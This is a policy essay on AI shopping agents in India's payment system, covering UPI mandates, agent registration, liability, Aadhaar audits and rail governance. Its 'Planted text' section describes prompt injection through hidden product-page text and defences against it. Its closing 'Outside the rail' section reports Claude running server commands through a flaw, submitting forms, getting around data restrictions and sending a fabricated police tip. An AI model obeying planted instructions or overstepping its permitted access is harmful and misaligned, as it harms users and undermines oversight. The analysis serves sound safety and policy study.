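Pine Labs, another Indian payments company, launched an agent payment protocol called P3P in June 2026. The customer authorises a mandate once, and the agent can then choose goods and pay without further approval. ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026) reports that P3P uses Single Block Multiple Debit, the older name for Reserve Pay, and a similar one-time mandate. A component called Grantex handles the agent's identity, permissions, spending controls and records. Shops' software can request payment with the standard web code 402, which means "payment required".

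The first service to go live was Gullak, a savings platform whose agent buys digital gold when the price reaches the user's target. Mistakes are unusually easy to prove with gold because the instruction consists of numbers. If the agent buys at the wrong price, the user can show this from the market price and the time of the payment, but there is no such test for an instruction to buy "usual groceries".

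Pine Labs says Grantex keeps the agent "within its bounds". UPI enforces only the mandate's terms, such as the amount and the expiry date. Grantex or the agent has to enforce other limits, such as a target price for gold or a preference for brown rice. If that software failed, the agent could spend whatever remained of the blocked funds.

### Google's AP2 and the card networks

Google published its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The first version focused on card payments and left instant bank transfers such as UPI for later. AP2's main idea is to turn a customer's instructions into signed records called mandates.

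If the user is present at the purchase, the shop first signs the basket, which commits it to supplying those items at that price. The user then signs the same basket with a key stored on a phone or another device. If the user will be absent, they instead sign an intent in advance, which describes the purchase in ordinary language and can include permitted shops or products and an expiry date. A further record shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

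These signatures are good evidence in some disputes. A shop cannot later deny the price it signed, and a user who signed the final basket cannot easily claim to have ordered something else. A signed intent is weaker evidence. The household's signature proves that it agreed to the words "the usual groceries for under Rs 2,000", but the dispute would probably be about what those words meant.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, deals mainly with identity. Many shops block automated visitors and need a way to let in legitimate shopping agents. Under the protocol, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature using the agent's public key, which it looks up in a directory. The signature covers the web address, the time and a single-use number, so nobody can copy an old request and send it again. A valid signature shows that the request came from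 an agent Visa has approved.

Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a token in place of the card number. The token is tied to that agent and to the permissions the cardholder gave, so a thief could not simply use it elsewhere. Mastercard also has a framework to help shops recognise registered agents. Apetrei reports that the company completed its first authenticated agent payment in India in 2026.

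AP2 is better at recording what the user agreed to, while the card networks' schemes are better at identifying the agent making the request. A shop could use both, but that still wouldn't confirm that the agent understood the household.

### One grocery order

Suppose the grocery agent chooses rice, lentils, cooking oil and vegetables from a supermarket for Rs 1,860 and pays through UPI Circle. Khaitan & Co describes the rules behind most of the checks below. The log is part of NPCI's planned protocol, as summarised in Vision IAS's *India may allow agentic AI-led UPI transactions under new NPCI protocol* (2026), a study note for civil service candidates.

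| Step | What NPCI or a bank checks | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The user approved the agent in a UPI app with two-factor authentication | The limits reflect what the user wants |
| Agent identity | The device and user identifiers match the registered ones | The software is still the version the bank evaluated |
| Basket | Nothing | The items are the usual groceries at a sensible price |
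| Payment | The amount is within the limits and the payee is a merchant in India | The agent had a good reason to choose that merchant |
| Log | NPCI keeps a record of the agent's payment | The shop and the agent's maker keep accurate records of the order |
| Dispute | Whether the payment succeeded | The agent followed its instructions |

The first gap is in the mandate. NPCI's limits apply to each payment and each month, but the household's limit is Rs 2,000 a week, or about Rs 8,700 a month. If the user entered Rs 8,700 as the monthly limit, the agent could spend it all in the first week with orders of Rs 5,000 and Rs 3,700. NPCI or the UPI app could fix this by adding a weekly limit, but a field for "usual groceries" would be much harder to add.

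One linking rule also fits software poorly, because it requires the user's phone and the new device to be physically close together. That is a sensible precaution for a watch or a car, but it is unclear what it means for an agent running in a distant data centre.

To check identity, the bank that serves the agent's maker records the identifiers at registration and must validate them at each payment. The user's bank validates them again before it debits the account. These checks should stop an unregistered program from using the household's delegation. They would not stop someone who had broken into the user's agent account, because the payment would carry the correct identifiers.

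The most reliable check is on the payment itself. Oracle's *UPI Circle (Full Delegation) APIs* describes software for banks in which the agent's bank compares the amount with the single-payment and monthly limits before it asks NPCI for authorisation. If the payment is within both limits and NPCI authorises it, Rs 1,860 goes to the supermarket without anyone entering a PIN.

Each merchant on UPI has a category code, which roughly indicates what a payment is for. Pine Labs' *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs* lists nine codes that Reserve Pay supports, including those for grocery shops, pharmacies and taxis. A mandate limited to the grocery code would stop an agent from buying a television at an electronics shop, but not from buying a gift card at a supermarket.

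The network could help preserve a record of the basket without seeing its contents. The shop could sign the list of items, as in AP2, and include a hash of the list in the payment request. NPCI would log the hash, and the shop and the agent's maker would keep the list. If the household later complained, neither company could substitute a different order without being detected. To protect privacy, the shop would need to add a secret random number to the list before hashing it, as with other logs.

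This would prove what the agent ordered, but somebody would still have to ask the household whether it wanted the order. The user could approve every basket, which UPI Circle's partial delegation already makes possible, but then the agent would save much less effort. It might be better for the agent to pay for ordinary orders without asking and check with the user about unusual ones. Seth suggests that users set limits on an agent's purchases, spending and timing, and decide which cases it has to refer back to them. A bank could require approval for a new shop or an unusually large total, but only the agent or the shop would notice that the household's brand of rice had changed.

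### Registration as a form of certification

A payment network operator that decides which agents may register is certifying them, since banks and shops will rely on its decision. Registration differs from most AI certificates because an agent that fails the assessment cannot use the registered route. A control built into the network's entry point enforces the assessor's judgement on every payment.

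The October 2025 rules already require NPCI to authorise a device or software before it can join UPI Circle, and the bank that brings it on to carry out due diligence and a security evaluation. Access starts with a limited group of users, and NPCI decides when to expand it. When Khaitan & Co reviewed the rules in November 2025, NPCI had not yet provided a list of permitted devices.

The bank's part of the test shares a weakness with Gujarat's pollution audits. If an agent's maker can choose among banks, and a bank gains business by approving the agent, a strict bank may lose customers to a lenient one. NPCI could assign the evaluator instead, or repeat a sample of the evaluations. It could also make banks pay for some of the losses from agents they approve. The quality of the test would then depend as much on the liability rules as on the written criteria.

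A security evaluation also covers only part of what users care about. It can show that the software protects payment credentials and customer data, but it is less likely to reveal that the agent favours shops that pay a commission. NPCI could add test purchases to the entry requirements, but it would then have to decide how many errors are acceptable, and as a payments organisation it has no special knowledge of groceries. If it tests only security, it should probably avoid calling registered agents "approved", because many households would take that to mean that the agents shop well.

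Like certifiers, NPCI also has to decide whether to register a company or one exact version of its agent, and when an update requires another test.

Among the other schemes, Visa and Mastercard decide which agents join their programmes, while under AP2's first version, shops and payment companies were expected to start with their own lists of trusted agents. With separate lists, a rejected developer can apply elsewhere, but developers face more tests. Ant International, Mastercard and Visa are working on a "Know Your Agent" framework to let their systems work together, according to 商傳媒. If networks accept one another's approvals, developers will save time but will have a reason to apply to the most lenient network first.

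Registration doesn't stop agents from posing as their users. A normal UPI payment requires a PIN, but a user might give the PIN to an agent that operates the phone. UPI Lite, a feature for small purchases, doesn't require one. Swaminathan asked how a bank's monitoring could distinguish a payment the customer wanted from one an agent made with the customer's genuine credentials. There is no good answer yet, so NPCI needs to make registration attractive. Higher limits and a promise of refunds, both only for registered agents, would help.

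### Who can stop an agent

On UPI Circle, the user can remove an agent in the UPI app. But according to Pine Labs' FAQs, Reserve Pay customers cannot revoke the block on their money in the app and must ask the merchant to release it. Otherwise, the money stays blocked until the mandate expires, which can take up to 90 days.

This is hard to reconcile with the company's statement to ANI that P3P keeps the consumer "in absolute control". Grantex might let a user withdraw the agent's permission, but getting the reserved money back would still depend on the merchant. Cashfree, another payments company, similarly gives merchants the tools to release unused money, cancel a mandate or refund a charge, according to its *Reserve Pay* documentation.

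This power protects a shop that has packed an order from a customer withdrawing the money before delivery. That justifies protecting the shop for an order it has accepted, but not for the remaining weeks of a 90-day block. NPCI could let customers stop new debits immediately while still letting the shop collect what they already owe.

Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account?* (2026) reports that the Reserve Bank is exploring a broader remedy, a switch that customers could use to restrict transactions when they suspect fraud. The bank is also considering delayed credit, approval by a trusted person and restrictions on incoming funds. The proposals respond to payment fraud in general, but they could also limit the damage from a faulty agent.

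For that, the switch would have to cover delegated payments and money already blocked for a merchant. Users should also be able to stop the agent without stopping their own payments, because someone who discovers that their grocery agent has been paying a fraudster may still need to buy medicine that evening. Delayed credit would leave time to cancel a mistaken order, but shops that deliver in minutes would have to trust that the money was coming.

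An operator can also stop an agent for all its users at once by suspending its registration. This is the strongest advantage of a registry over an ordinary certificate, because nobody has to persuade each bank and shop to block the agent. But a mistaken suspension would do more harm, because it would also affect every user.

### Who pays for a mistake

At an industry event in October 2026, Nirav Kamdar, the chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, ruled out holding the agent responsible. "It has to be the human or the regulated entity" behind it, he said, according to Business Standard's *BFSI Summit* (2026). The customer could bear the loss if their mandate lacked suitable safeguards or a clear intent, while the regulated company responsible for the agent could pay if the agent exceeded a clear mandate.

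The second half of this rule is sound, and the payment records would often show whether the agent had exceeded its limits. The first half is harder on customers than it appears, because no household can specify every brand, size and acceptable substitute. If every gap in the instructions counts against the customer, a developer can reduce its own liability by asking for vague instructions.

Much of the difficulty concerns an agent that stays within a reasonable mandate and still makes a bad purchase. Suppose it spends Rs 1,860 on baby food for a household with no baby. Existing payment rules don't help much:

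- If the payment fails, the answer is clear. NPCI's rules for software on UPI Circle require banks to follow the Reserve Bank's 2019 standards for failed payments. When money leaves an account but the shop gets no confirmation, the bank must reverse the payment within five days or pay the customer Rs 100 for each further day.
- If a thief makes the payment, Reserve Bank rules limit the loss of a customer who reports it promptly.
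- The baby food falls under neither rule, because the payment succeeded and the customer had authorised the agent to make it.

Rishi Chhabra, who runs Visa's business in India, said at the same event that the existing rules "weren't defined for the agent world". NPCI plans a liability framework, but its details are not public. UPI Circle's rules for software require an online system for resolving disputes, where the household can complain, but this requirement does not determine who should win.

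There is a good case for making the agent's maker pay for most such errors. Suppose the agent gets 1% of weekly orders wrong, and each bad order wastes Rs 1,000. The average cost to a household is Rs 10 a week, or about Rs 520 a year. Few people would spend an afternoon pursuing a claim for Rs 1,000, and they cannot fix the agent themselves. If the maker has ten million users and must refund them all, the same errors cost it Rs 100 million a week, which gives it a strong reason to reduce them. It can include the remaining cost in its price.

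Refunds on request would invite abuse, since a household could eat the groceries and then say it never wanted them. Shops already limit this by asking for unopened goods back, which works for baby food but not for ripe mangoes. The agent's maker could refund small errors automatically up to an annual limit and investigate larger claims. Where the shop sent the wrong item or misdescribed it, the shop should pay, and a signed basket would make the shop's mistake easier to prove.

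The burden of proof matters as much as the rule, because the household knows what arrived, but the maker has the instructions, the agent's version and the record of how the agent chose. As a condition of registration, NPCI could require the maker to keep these records, produce them in a dispute, and pay the refund if it can't produce them.

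## Who runs the rail and who checks the operator

NPCI could require the companies behind shopping agents to keep records and pay refunds. But users also need protection from NPCI's own mistakes, because a bad rule on a shared rail affects everyone the rule covers. For example, if NPCI let agents pay only merchants with a grocery code, no agent in India could pay a village grocer whose bank had entered the wrong code. The best evidence on such errors comes from India's food rations, which many households can collect only after an Aadhaar check.

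### Food rations in Jharkhand

About 800 million Indians can get subsidised grain from local ration shops. Some shopkeepers give households less than they are owed and sell the rest. Economists use the word "leakage" for grain that the government supplies but households never receive.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) examines whether Aadhaar checks reduced leakage in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. In an area with about 15 million beneficiaries, the state made the checks compulsory in 87 of 132 sub-districts, chosen at random. In those 87, a household member had to pass a check, usually by fingerprint, to collect the household's grain. The other 45 served as a comparison group.

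The checks alone did not reduce leakage. Most of the cheating involved quantities rather than identities, so a shopkeeper could scan the right person's finger and then hand over too little grain. The checks also reduced the value of the grain received by households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card, about 23% of the total at the start, by about 10%.

In mid-2017 the state began using the machines' records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left over, and sent the shop that much less. Leakage fell sharply, but some shopkeepers no longer had the leftover grain and passed the shortage on to their customers. In the areas with compulsory checks, about two thirds of the cut in supply came out of leakage and one third out of what households received. This result is less certain than the first because it compares the same places before and after the change.

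At some point during the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits. Muralidharan and colleagues mainly blame how the state managed the transition. That seems right, since the state's formula worked as its designers intended, but they had wrongly assumed that the shops still had the grain. A trial in a few dozen shops might have exposed the mistake before it affected millions of people.

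An earlier experiment went much better. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studied biometric smartcards for wages and pensions in the state of Andhra Pradesh, which introduced them in random order across 157 sub-districts with 19 million people. Wage payments became faster, more predictable and less corrupt, and people did not lose access to the programme. The state had only partly implemented the system and kept paying many people without a card, which probably protected people whom the new system would have excluded. The two states' programmes also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the better result came from paying people without cards.

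### The government's reply

The government accepts that Aadhaar checks sometimes fail. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026), a reply to Parliament, lists poor connections, faulty devices and mismatched fingerprints among the causes. The ministry says people can now use a one-time code or a face scan instead. It adds that the Aadhaar Act forbids anyone to deny benefits to an eligible person because a check failed, and requires another way to identify them. The Supreme Court said much the same in its 2018 judgment, which also limited how long the central authority may keep its records.

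This is a good rule, but a shopkeeper has to apply it when a customer's identity check fails. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, also cannot tell how often the rule is broken. The ministry says UIDAI keeps no information on why an organisation checks someone's identity. This protects privacy, but UIDAI cannot distinguish a failed check that left a family without its rice from one that delayed a new SIM card, so state food departments would have to count the lost rations.

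UIDAI has also argued that people who fail once can try again. It told the national auditor that 74–76% of fingerprint checks succeeded in 2019–20, up from 70–72% three years earlier, though the auditor received no evidence for these figures. If every attempt had an independent 75% chance of success, only about 1.6% of people would fail three times in a row. But failures aren't independent, because a labourer with worn fingertips still has them on the second attempt. Suppose 80% of people succeed on 90% of their attempts, and the other 20% succeed on only 15%. The average success rate is still 75%, but about 12% of people fail all three attempts, and nearly all of them belong to the second group.

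That group still has trouble. PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026) describes a parliamentary committee's July findings on the ration system. By then officials had linked 99.8% of ration cards to Aadhaar, but the committee still found recurring fingerprint failures among elderly people and manual labourers, poor connections, and unresolved complaints. It asked for other ways to verify people.

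Defenders of the checks can point to the 68 million ration cards that officials removed between 2013 and 2025, which the committee says improved the targeting of the subsidy. Some of those cards were in the names of people who had died or never existed, but it is unclear from the total how many belonged to real families who had missed a deadline or failed a check. The committee also noted that the scheme had room for another 7.9 million people and asked officials to find eligible households that had been left out.

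### Overrides

The obvious remedy is an override, which lets a shopkeeper hand over the grain after a failed check. But a dishonest shopkeeper could invent failures and sell the grain, so somebody has to check the overrides. Suppose a shop serves 400 households and 3% of them cannot pass the fingerprint check. An honest shopkeeper would use about 12 overrides a month. If another shop of the same size reported 60, an inspector could phone five of those 60 households at random. If 48 of the overrides were false, the chance that all five were genuine would be about one in 7,000.

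This works only if the inspector can reach the households, and some of the people most likely to need an override don't have a phone. But it is much cheaper than visiting every shop, and the household gets its food while the inspector investigates. Muralidharan and colleagues later reviewed a decade of biometric checks in Indian welfare and put safeguards first among their five policy suggestions.

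An override is simpler for the grocery agent because, if NPCI wrongly blocks it, the user can usually pay with a PIN. This doesn't work if the user is ill, cannot use the app or has handed over so many tasks that they don't notice the order has failed. An agent that collects a pension or renews a prescription would need to refer the case to a person whom the operator has authorized to approve it.

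### An operator without a general law

Users who want more than an override need to know what the operator owes them, which in India depends on the rail. Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026) point out in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home* that no Indian statute defines DPI or specifies which safeguards come with it, although India has signed agreements to help at least 24 countries build their own. Aadhaar has its own Act and a statutory authority, whereas NPCI and some other operators are state-backed non-profit companies not covered by the law that lets citizens request documents from public authorities.

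NPCI decides who can join UPI and on what terms, but it also competes on the network by promoting its own payment app, BHIM. In 2016, a committee appointed by the finance ministry recommended that NPCI separate its infrastructure from its regulatory functions and spread its ownership more widely, since ten large banks held about three quarters of the shares. Rajkotwala and Jadhav say the recommendations weren't binding and nobody carried them out. If NPCI has favoured BHIM, that hasn't stopped PhonePe and Google Pay from together handling more than three quarters of UPI's payments. The conflict of interest could matter more if NPCI offered its own shopping agent while deciding which rival agents could register.

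Digi Yatra, which uses face recognition to check passengers at Indian airports, shows what can go wrong when nobody has to verify an operator's description of its system. The government said that passengers' data was stored on their phones and shared only with airports. In 2024, when the system had already reached millions of travellers, reporters alleged that the original app also sent data to cloud servers associated with the private company that had built it. India's data protection act requires impact assessments and independent audits only of companies the government has designated, so a system can serve the whole country without either.

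Rajkotwala and Jadhav are right about the missing definition, but they go too far when they write that DPI operators in India have no legal obligations to protect rights. The data protection act will apply to them, the Reserve Bank supervises NPCI under the 2007 payments law, and the Aadhaar Act contains the ban on denying benefits. A general law on DPI could fill gaps, above all by requiring an independent assessment before launch and a right of appeal. Jharkhand is a reason not to expect too much from such a law, because the Aadhaar Act was already in force when those families lost their grain.

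### Access to the rail and power over it

Some people hope that agents will give citizens more power over systems like these. *Doot*, a white paper, proposes that every Indian should have a personal AI agent built on the country's DPI. Ramesh Raskar of MIT gave the example of a 70-year-old woman in rural Bihar whose agent would plan her pilgrimage to the Kumbh Mela, a huge Hindu festival. It would arrange her travel and lodging and make sure the food suited her.

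Sajjanhar (2026), in *AI Agents and the Next Layer of India’s Digital Infrastructure*, replies that such an agent offers "mediated access, not infrastructural authority". The woman could use more services, but other people would still decide what counts as valid identification, which data the agent can see and which goals to build into it. Sajjanhar, who teaches politics at the University of East Anglia, also asks how anyone would notice and contest an error when agents deal with one another continuously. If the woman arrives and has no bed, the error might lie with her agent, the hostel's agent, the payment network or the identity check.

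Sajjanhar's distinction still holds even if ordinary users never had authority over payment networks and a traveller who struggles with apps reasonably cares more about getting a bed. An agent could help her complain by keeping the reference numbers, finding the right office and writing every week until somebody answered, which many people lack the time or confidence to do. But the complaint achieves nothing unless somebody outside the operator has the power to overturn the decision.

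### The UN's safeguards

The United Nations has tried to describe a well-run rail in its safeguards framework, which it released in September 2024, according to UNDP's *UN Releases Universal DPI Safeguards Framework* (2024). The Universal DPI Safeguards Initiative's *Universal DPI Safeguards Hub* lists 18 principles, 13 risks and about 300 recommended processes and practices, which cover a system from conception to daily operation. The principles include "Do not exclude" and "Ensure effective remedy and redress".

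The Universal DPI Safeguards Initiative's *F5.5 Implement independent oversight and impartial grievance adjudication* is one of the more useful recommendations and would address much of Sajjanhar's question about contesting errors. It calls for independent monitoring to find exclusion, misuse and failures, and for quick, cheap reviews of disputes by independent authorities that can order a remedy. Another recommendation is to compare DPI with other policies before building it. In Jharkhand, officials might have asked whether weighing the grain in front of the customer would reduce short measures more than checking fingerprints would.

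The framework consists of guidelines, so the UN does not penalize operators that ignore them. It does not certify anyone either. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open-source software for public purposes, has encouraged software projects to describe how they follow the framework, but the projects write these accounts themselves. Global Partners Digital (2026) has since published a method for assessing how DPI affects human rights and the rule of law, which governments, companies and civil society can use at any stage from planning to shutdown. Methods like this make it easier to assess an operator properly, but the assessor still needs access to the operator's records.

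### The audit of Aadhaar's operator

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, has already examined a rail operator. Its report, *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*, covers UIDAI's work from 2014 to 2019, with some figures up to March 2021. The auditor is an independent office created by the constitution. Unlike polluting factories in Gujarat, UIDAI could not choose its auditor or replace a strict one.

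The audit found problems that UIDAI's software had not prevented. By November 2019, UIDAI had cancelled about 475,000 duplicate Aadhaar numbers, although the system's main purpose is to give each person exactly one. That is a tiny share of more than a billion numbers, but some numbers belonging to different people had the same biometric data attached, which could be serious for those people. UIDAI also let staff accept a poor fingerprint scan after four failed attempts at a better one. This kept people from being turned away, but could cause problems at later checks.

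In 2018–19 UIDAI charged residents for 22.3 million voluntary updates to their biometric data. Some updates were necessary because fingerprints change with age and manual work. But UIDAI said it could not determine why checks failed, and the auditor reasonably objected to charging people when the original scan might have been faulty. Charging for corrections also gives an operator less reason to get the scan right the first time.

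The auditor also examined how UIDAI supervised the organisations, such as banks, that ask it to verify people's identities. Each was supposed to have a certified outside auditor check its systems every year, and UIDAI could also conduct its own audits.

| Year | Organisations requesting checks | Audited by a certified outsider | Audited by UIDAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 355 | 121 | 8 |
| 2017–18 | 308 | 110 | 29 |
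| 2018–19 | 204 | 106 | 8 |

UIDAI had the technical means to enforce its rule by refusing requests from any organisation without a current audit. It did not do so, perhaps because cutting off a bank would also have hurt the bank's customers. The auditor suggested that UIDAI consider suspending organisations without a current audit.

UIDAI got results when it enforced a rule through its software, though late. In early 2017 it told organisations to prove by the end of March, through an outside audit, that their apps could not store people's fingerprints, but it received no audit reports by the deadline. It also planned to accept only certified scanners, which encrypt the fingerprint inside the device, from June 2017, but postponed this until April 2018 to avoid disrupting services. In the year before the change, organisations made about 3.85 billion requests that return a person's details,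 and the auditor found no assurance that their apps hadn't stored fingerprints. After April 2018 the system rejected the old scanners.

UIDAI held an ISO 27001 certificate, for managing information security, throughout much of this, and the auditor listed it among UIDAI's good practices. UIDAI could hold the certificate despite the failings because it covered UIDAI's own management system, and many of the failings concerned the organisations connected to UIDAI. The certificate did not prove that Aadhaar data was safe everywhere, and it came from a testing body that belongs to the same ministry as UIDAI.

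The audit's worst weakness was limited access. UIDAI delayed or withheld files on information security, complaints, details of identity checks and the audits of connected organisations. The auditor disclosed this and gave no assurance on those matters. The audit was also slow. Work began in February 2019, and the report reached Parliament in April 2022, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Audit Report on ‘Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India’ Presented* (2022). UIDAI had agreed to the recommendations in October 2020, but in July 2025 a parliamentary committee was still questioning officials about mismatched biometrics that left people without their benefits, as Shemin Joy reported in the *Deccan Herald*.

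An independent assessor can learn a lot about a rail, including things its operator does not know. But an audit that takes three years is far too slow to be the main check on a payment network whose agents may change every month.

### Public and private operators

Alan Chan argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that private companies will build most of the infrastructure for agents because it makes their products more valuable. People are more likely to use an agent if they can limit its spending, preview its actions and undo its mistakes. Website operators want to block malicious agents and admit useful ones, and agents need common protocols to deal with one another. The payment schemes from Google, Visa, Mastercard and Pine Labs fit this prediction.

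Chan expects companies to do less about risks that no single customer pays them to address. One example is a malicious web page that hijacks the agents of many businesses at once. Companies could detect such an attack sooner by pooling anonymised data on how agents behave, but competitors may not want to share it. The United States created its council for monitoring financial stability only after the 2008 crisis, and oversight of agents could be similarly delayed.

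Chan also suggests three tests for whatever companies build, and they work just as well for a public operator:

- **Security** means that attackers cannot easily break the system or steal data from it. Chan is fairly optimistic here, because large technology companies depend on their reputation for security and have improved it before, for example by encrypting traffic to websites.
- **Neutrality** means that the system works equally well for all agents. A company could give its own agents higher rate limits, or secretly exempt them from the checks that block others.
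- **Interoperability** means that similar systems work together. If an agent's good record on one platform does not count on another, its maker may be stuck with the first.

UPI does well on the third test, since customers of hundreds of banks can pay one another through competing apps. Its neutrality is harder to judge because NPCI both writes the rules and has an app. Public rails don't automatically prevent concentration. Deshmukh and Diepeveen (2025) note in *Digital Public Infrastructure* that multinational companies control about 85% of the market for apps on one such payment system, and that private companies hold valuable transaction data. They also mention a contact-tracing app whose published source code differed from the code people were running, so an operator's claim to be open needs checking too.

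Chan thinks governments are clearly needed for only one task, letting agents prove a user's official identity, because only governments can confirm that their own documents are genuine. Otherwise, Chan would have them monitor the market for now. Consumer agencies could test new agents and infrastructure, for instance, and governments could regulate or build a trusted institution if evidence of harm appeared. Waiting for evidence is sensible for a messaging protocol that developers can abandon, but riskier for a payment network, because millions of users and thousands of shops may depend on the operator by the time a regulator has good evidence of favouritism. Chan acknowledges that governments may lack the skill to build infrastructure, and that people may avoid government systems for fear of surveillance.

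### Replacing an operator or a certifier

Somebody should be able to replace an operator or a certifier that does its job badly, and certifiers look much easier to replace than operators. A regulator can approve several certifiers, and if one loses its approval, the others can take over its clients. In 2018 UIDAI appointed the accounting firm Deloitte for three years to assess the organisations connected to Aadhaar. When the term ended, UIDAI could choose another firm without anyone needing a new Aadhaar number.

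A rail operator is hard to replace because the rail's value comes from everyone else using it. A new payment network with better rules would be useless to a shopper until shops joined, and shops would wait for shoppers to join first. In 2020 the Reserve Bank invited companies to apply to set up rivals to NPCI, but by the end of 2023 it had approved none.

Even an operator's contractors can become hard to remove. Digi Yatra's foundation is in court with the company that built its original app over who owns the software. UIDAI's auditor found that an outside body had supplied UIDAI with staff to help state governments for more than nine years, under a scheme the cabinet had approved for one year. UIDAI had also relied on outsiders for technical skills instead of building its own. An operator that depends on outsiders in these ways may struggle to correct its own software, even if the regulator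 orders it to.

The advantage of certifiers is smaller than it seems, however, because making them easy to replace does harm when the company being examined controls the replacement, as in Gujarat. Certifiers can also become hard to replace. Browser makers needed many months to remove Symantec because so many websites relied on its certificates, and very few organisations could take over METR's work inside AI companies.

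A government that can't replace a rail operator can still divide the operator's powers. NPCI could go on running UPI while the Reserve Bank approved the rules for agents and a separate body heard appeals. The appeals body could order NPCI to restore a wrongly blocked agent or compensate a user, and a government could replace the body's members without interrupting payments. NPCI would probably object that outsiders would slow urgent decisions, so it could keep the power to block an agent immediately, provided it gave reasons and the appeals body reviewed the decision within a few days.

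## Which harms each approach stops

Even with good rules and a fair appeals process, a payment network can't detect every harm, and assessors can't foresee them all. The five cases below assume NPCI enforces its rules honestly and assessors are competent and independent, so they show both approaches at their best.

### Spending beyond the mandate

Suppose the grocery agent misreads a quantity and tries to pay Rs 6,000 through UPI Circle, which limits each payment to Rs 5,000. UPI blocks the payment, whatever caused the mistake. If the mistake is rare, an assessor certifying the agent would need a huge number of trials to find it.

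Assessors are better at finding design faults that occur every time. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. While the agent negotiates over several days, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its own system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. An assessor who lowered the limit halfway through a test would find this fault in a single run.

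If a payment network stored the limit, it would check the price against the current limit and refuse the payment. But by then the agent has agreed to buy the servers, and the supplier may still have a claim against the company. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents confirm their authority just before they commit to a deal, and that marketplaces add a cooling-off period. A payment network can't do either alone, because the agreement comes before the payment.

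### Planted text

Attackers can plant text that an agent will read and treat as an instruction. For example, an attacker might use hidden text on a product page to tell shopping agents to choose the most expensive cooking oil. If the grocery agent follows that instruction and places a Rs 1,860 order at a registered supermarket, the payment passes every check on UPI.

Such attempts are common in some places. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, which found 506 attempts in 72 hours. The study did not count successes, and a site full of agents is an obvious target, so ordinary shops may have far fewer. Moltbook also had a flaw that let people edit existing posts without authorisation, so a page could become harmful after somebody had checked it.

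An assessor can attack the agent with planted text and count how often the agent obeys it. Suppose the agent resists 99% of attempts. If an attacker tries 100 different texts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one works. The attacker can then use that text against every household with the same agent. A high score therefore mostly means that attackers will need more attempts.

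The agent's design may offer more lasting protection. Reid and colleagues recommend that a quarantined agent, which has no power to act, rephrase untrusted text before the main agent uses it. A planted command then can't trigger a purchase directly. This should work better against commands than against false claims. If the page includes a false claim that doctors recommend the oil, the rephrased version may still include it.

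The payment record becomes useful once people complain. If hundreds of households report unwanted purchases from the same shop, NPCI can trace the payments and ask the shop's bank to investigate. The culprit is harder to find if the planted text promotes a brand that many shops sell, because the money then goes to honest supermarkets.

### Many agents with the same fault

When agents on one model fail together, an aggregate cap limits the loss if spending jumps, but an operator could also detect much smaller changes by watching average spending. Suppose one million grocery orders average Rs 1,500 and typically vary by about Rs 500. An extra Rs 30 on one order would be within normal variation, but if the orders are independent, their average varies by chance by only about half a rupee, so a Rs 30 rise in the average would stand out.

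The operator would still have to work out why the average had risen. A festival or higher rice prices could also raise it, but would affect other developers' agents too. If only one developer's average rose, NPCI could ask that developer to investigate.

An assessor who tests an update before release will quickly find a fault that affects every order, but it is much harder to find one that appears only after a supermarket redesigns its website.

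Using several models offers limited protection because different models often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If two models chose wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. The study used test questions rather than shopping decisions, but households that use competing grocery agents may still suffer the same mistakes.

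Developers also cannot safely assume that a second agent will correct the first. In another experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, adding one persuasive hostile agent to a debate among agents reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

Agents can also cause harm together when none of them is faulty. For example, a million agents might all switch to the cheapest energy supplier, then all switch again when it raises its price. Something similar has happened with older software. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate. An assessor examining one of those programs would have found only that it tried to make money.

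Reid and colleagues propose shared test environments, where agents from different companies interact, and monitoring across whole markets. A payment network could provide some of the data for this monitoring, but UPI would provide little price data because it doesn't record what people buy.

Certification could also improve the operator's monitoring. If each certificate named the underlying model, NPCI could add up payments by model as well as by app or developer.

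### Outside the rail

On the open web, an agent can do harm without paying anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

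Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank. No payment network could have stopped this. The police could require proof of identity, but would then lose tips from people afraid to give their names.

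Claude worked around some restrictions on data that required a fee. If an agent gets such data without paying, there is no payment for a rail to check. A refused payment might also lead an agent to try another route, so assessors should block some test payments and watch what the agent does next.

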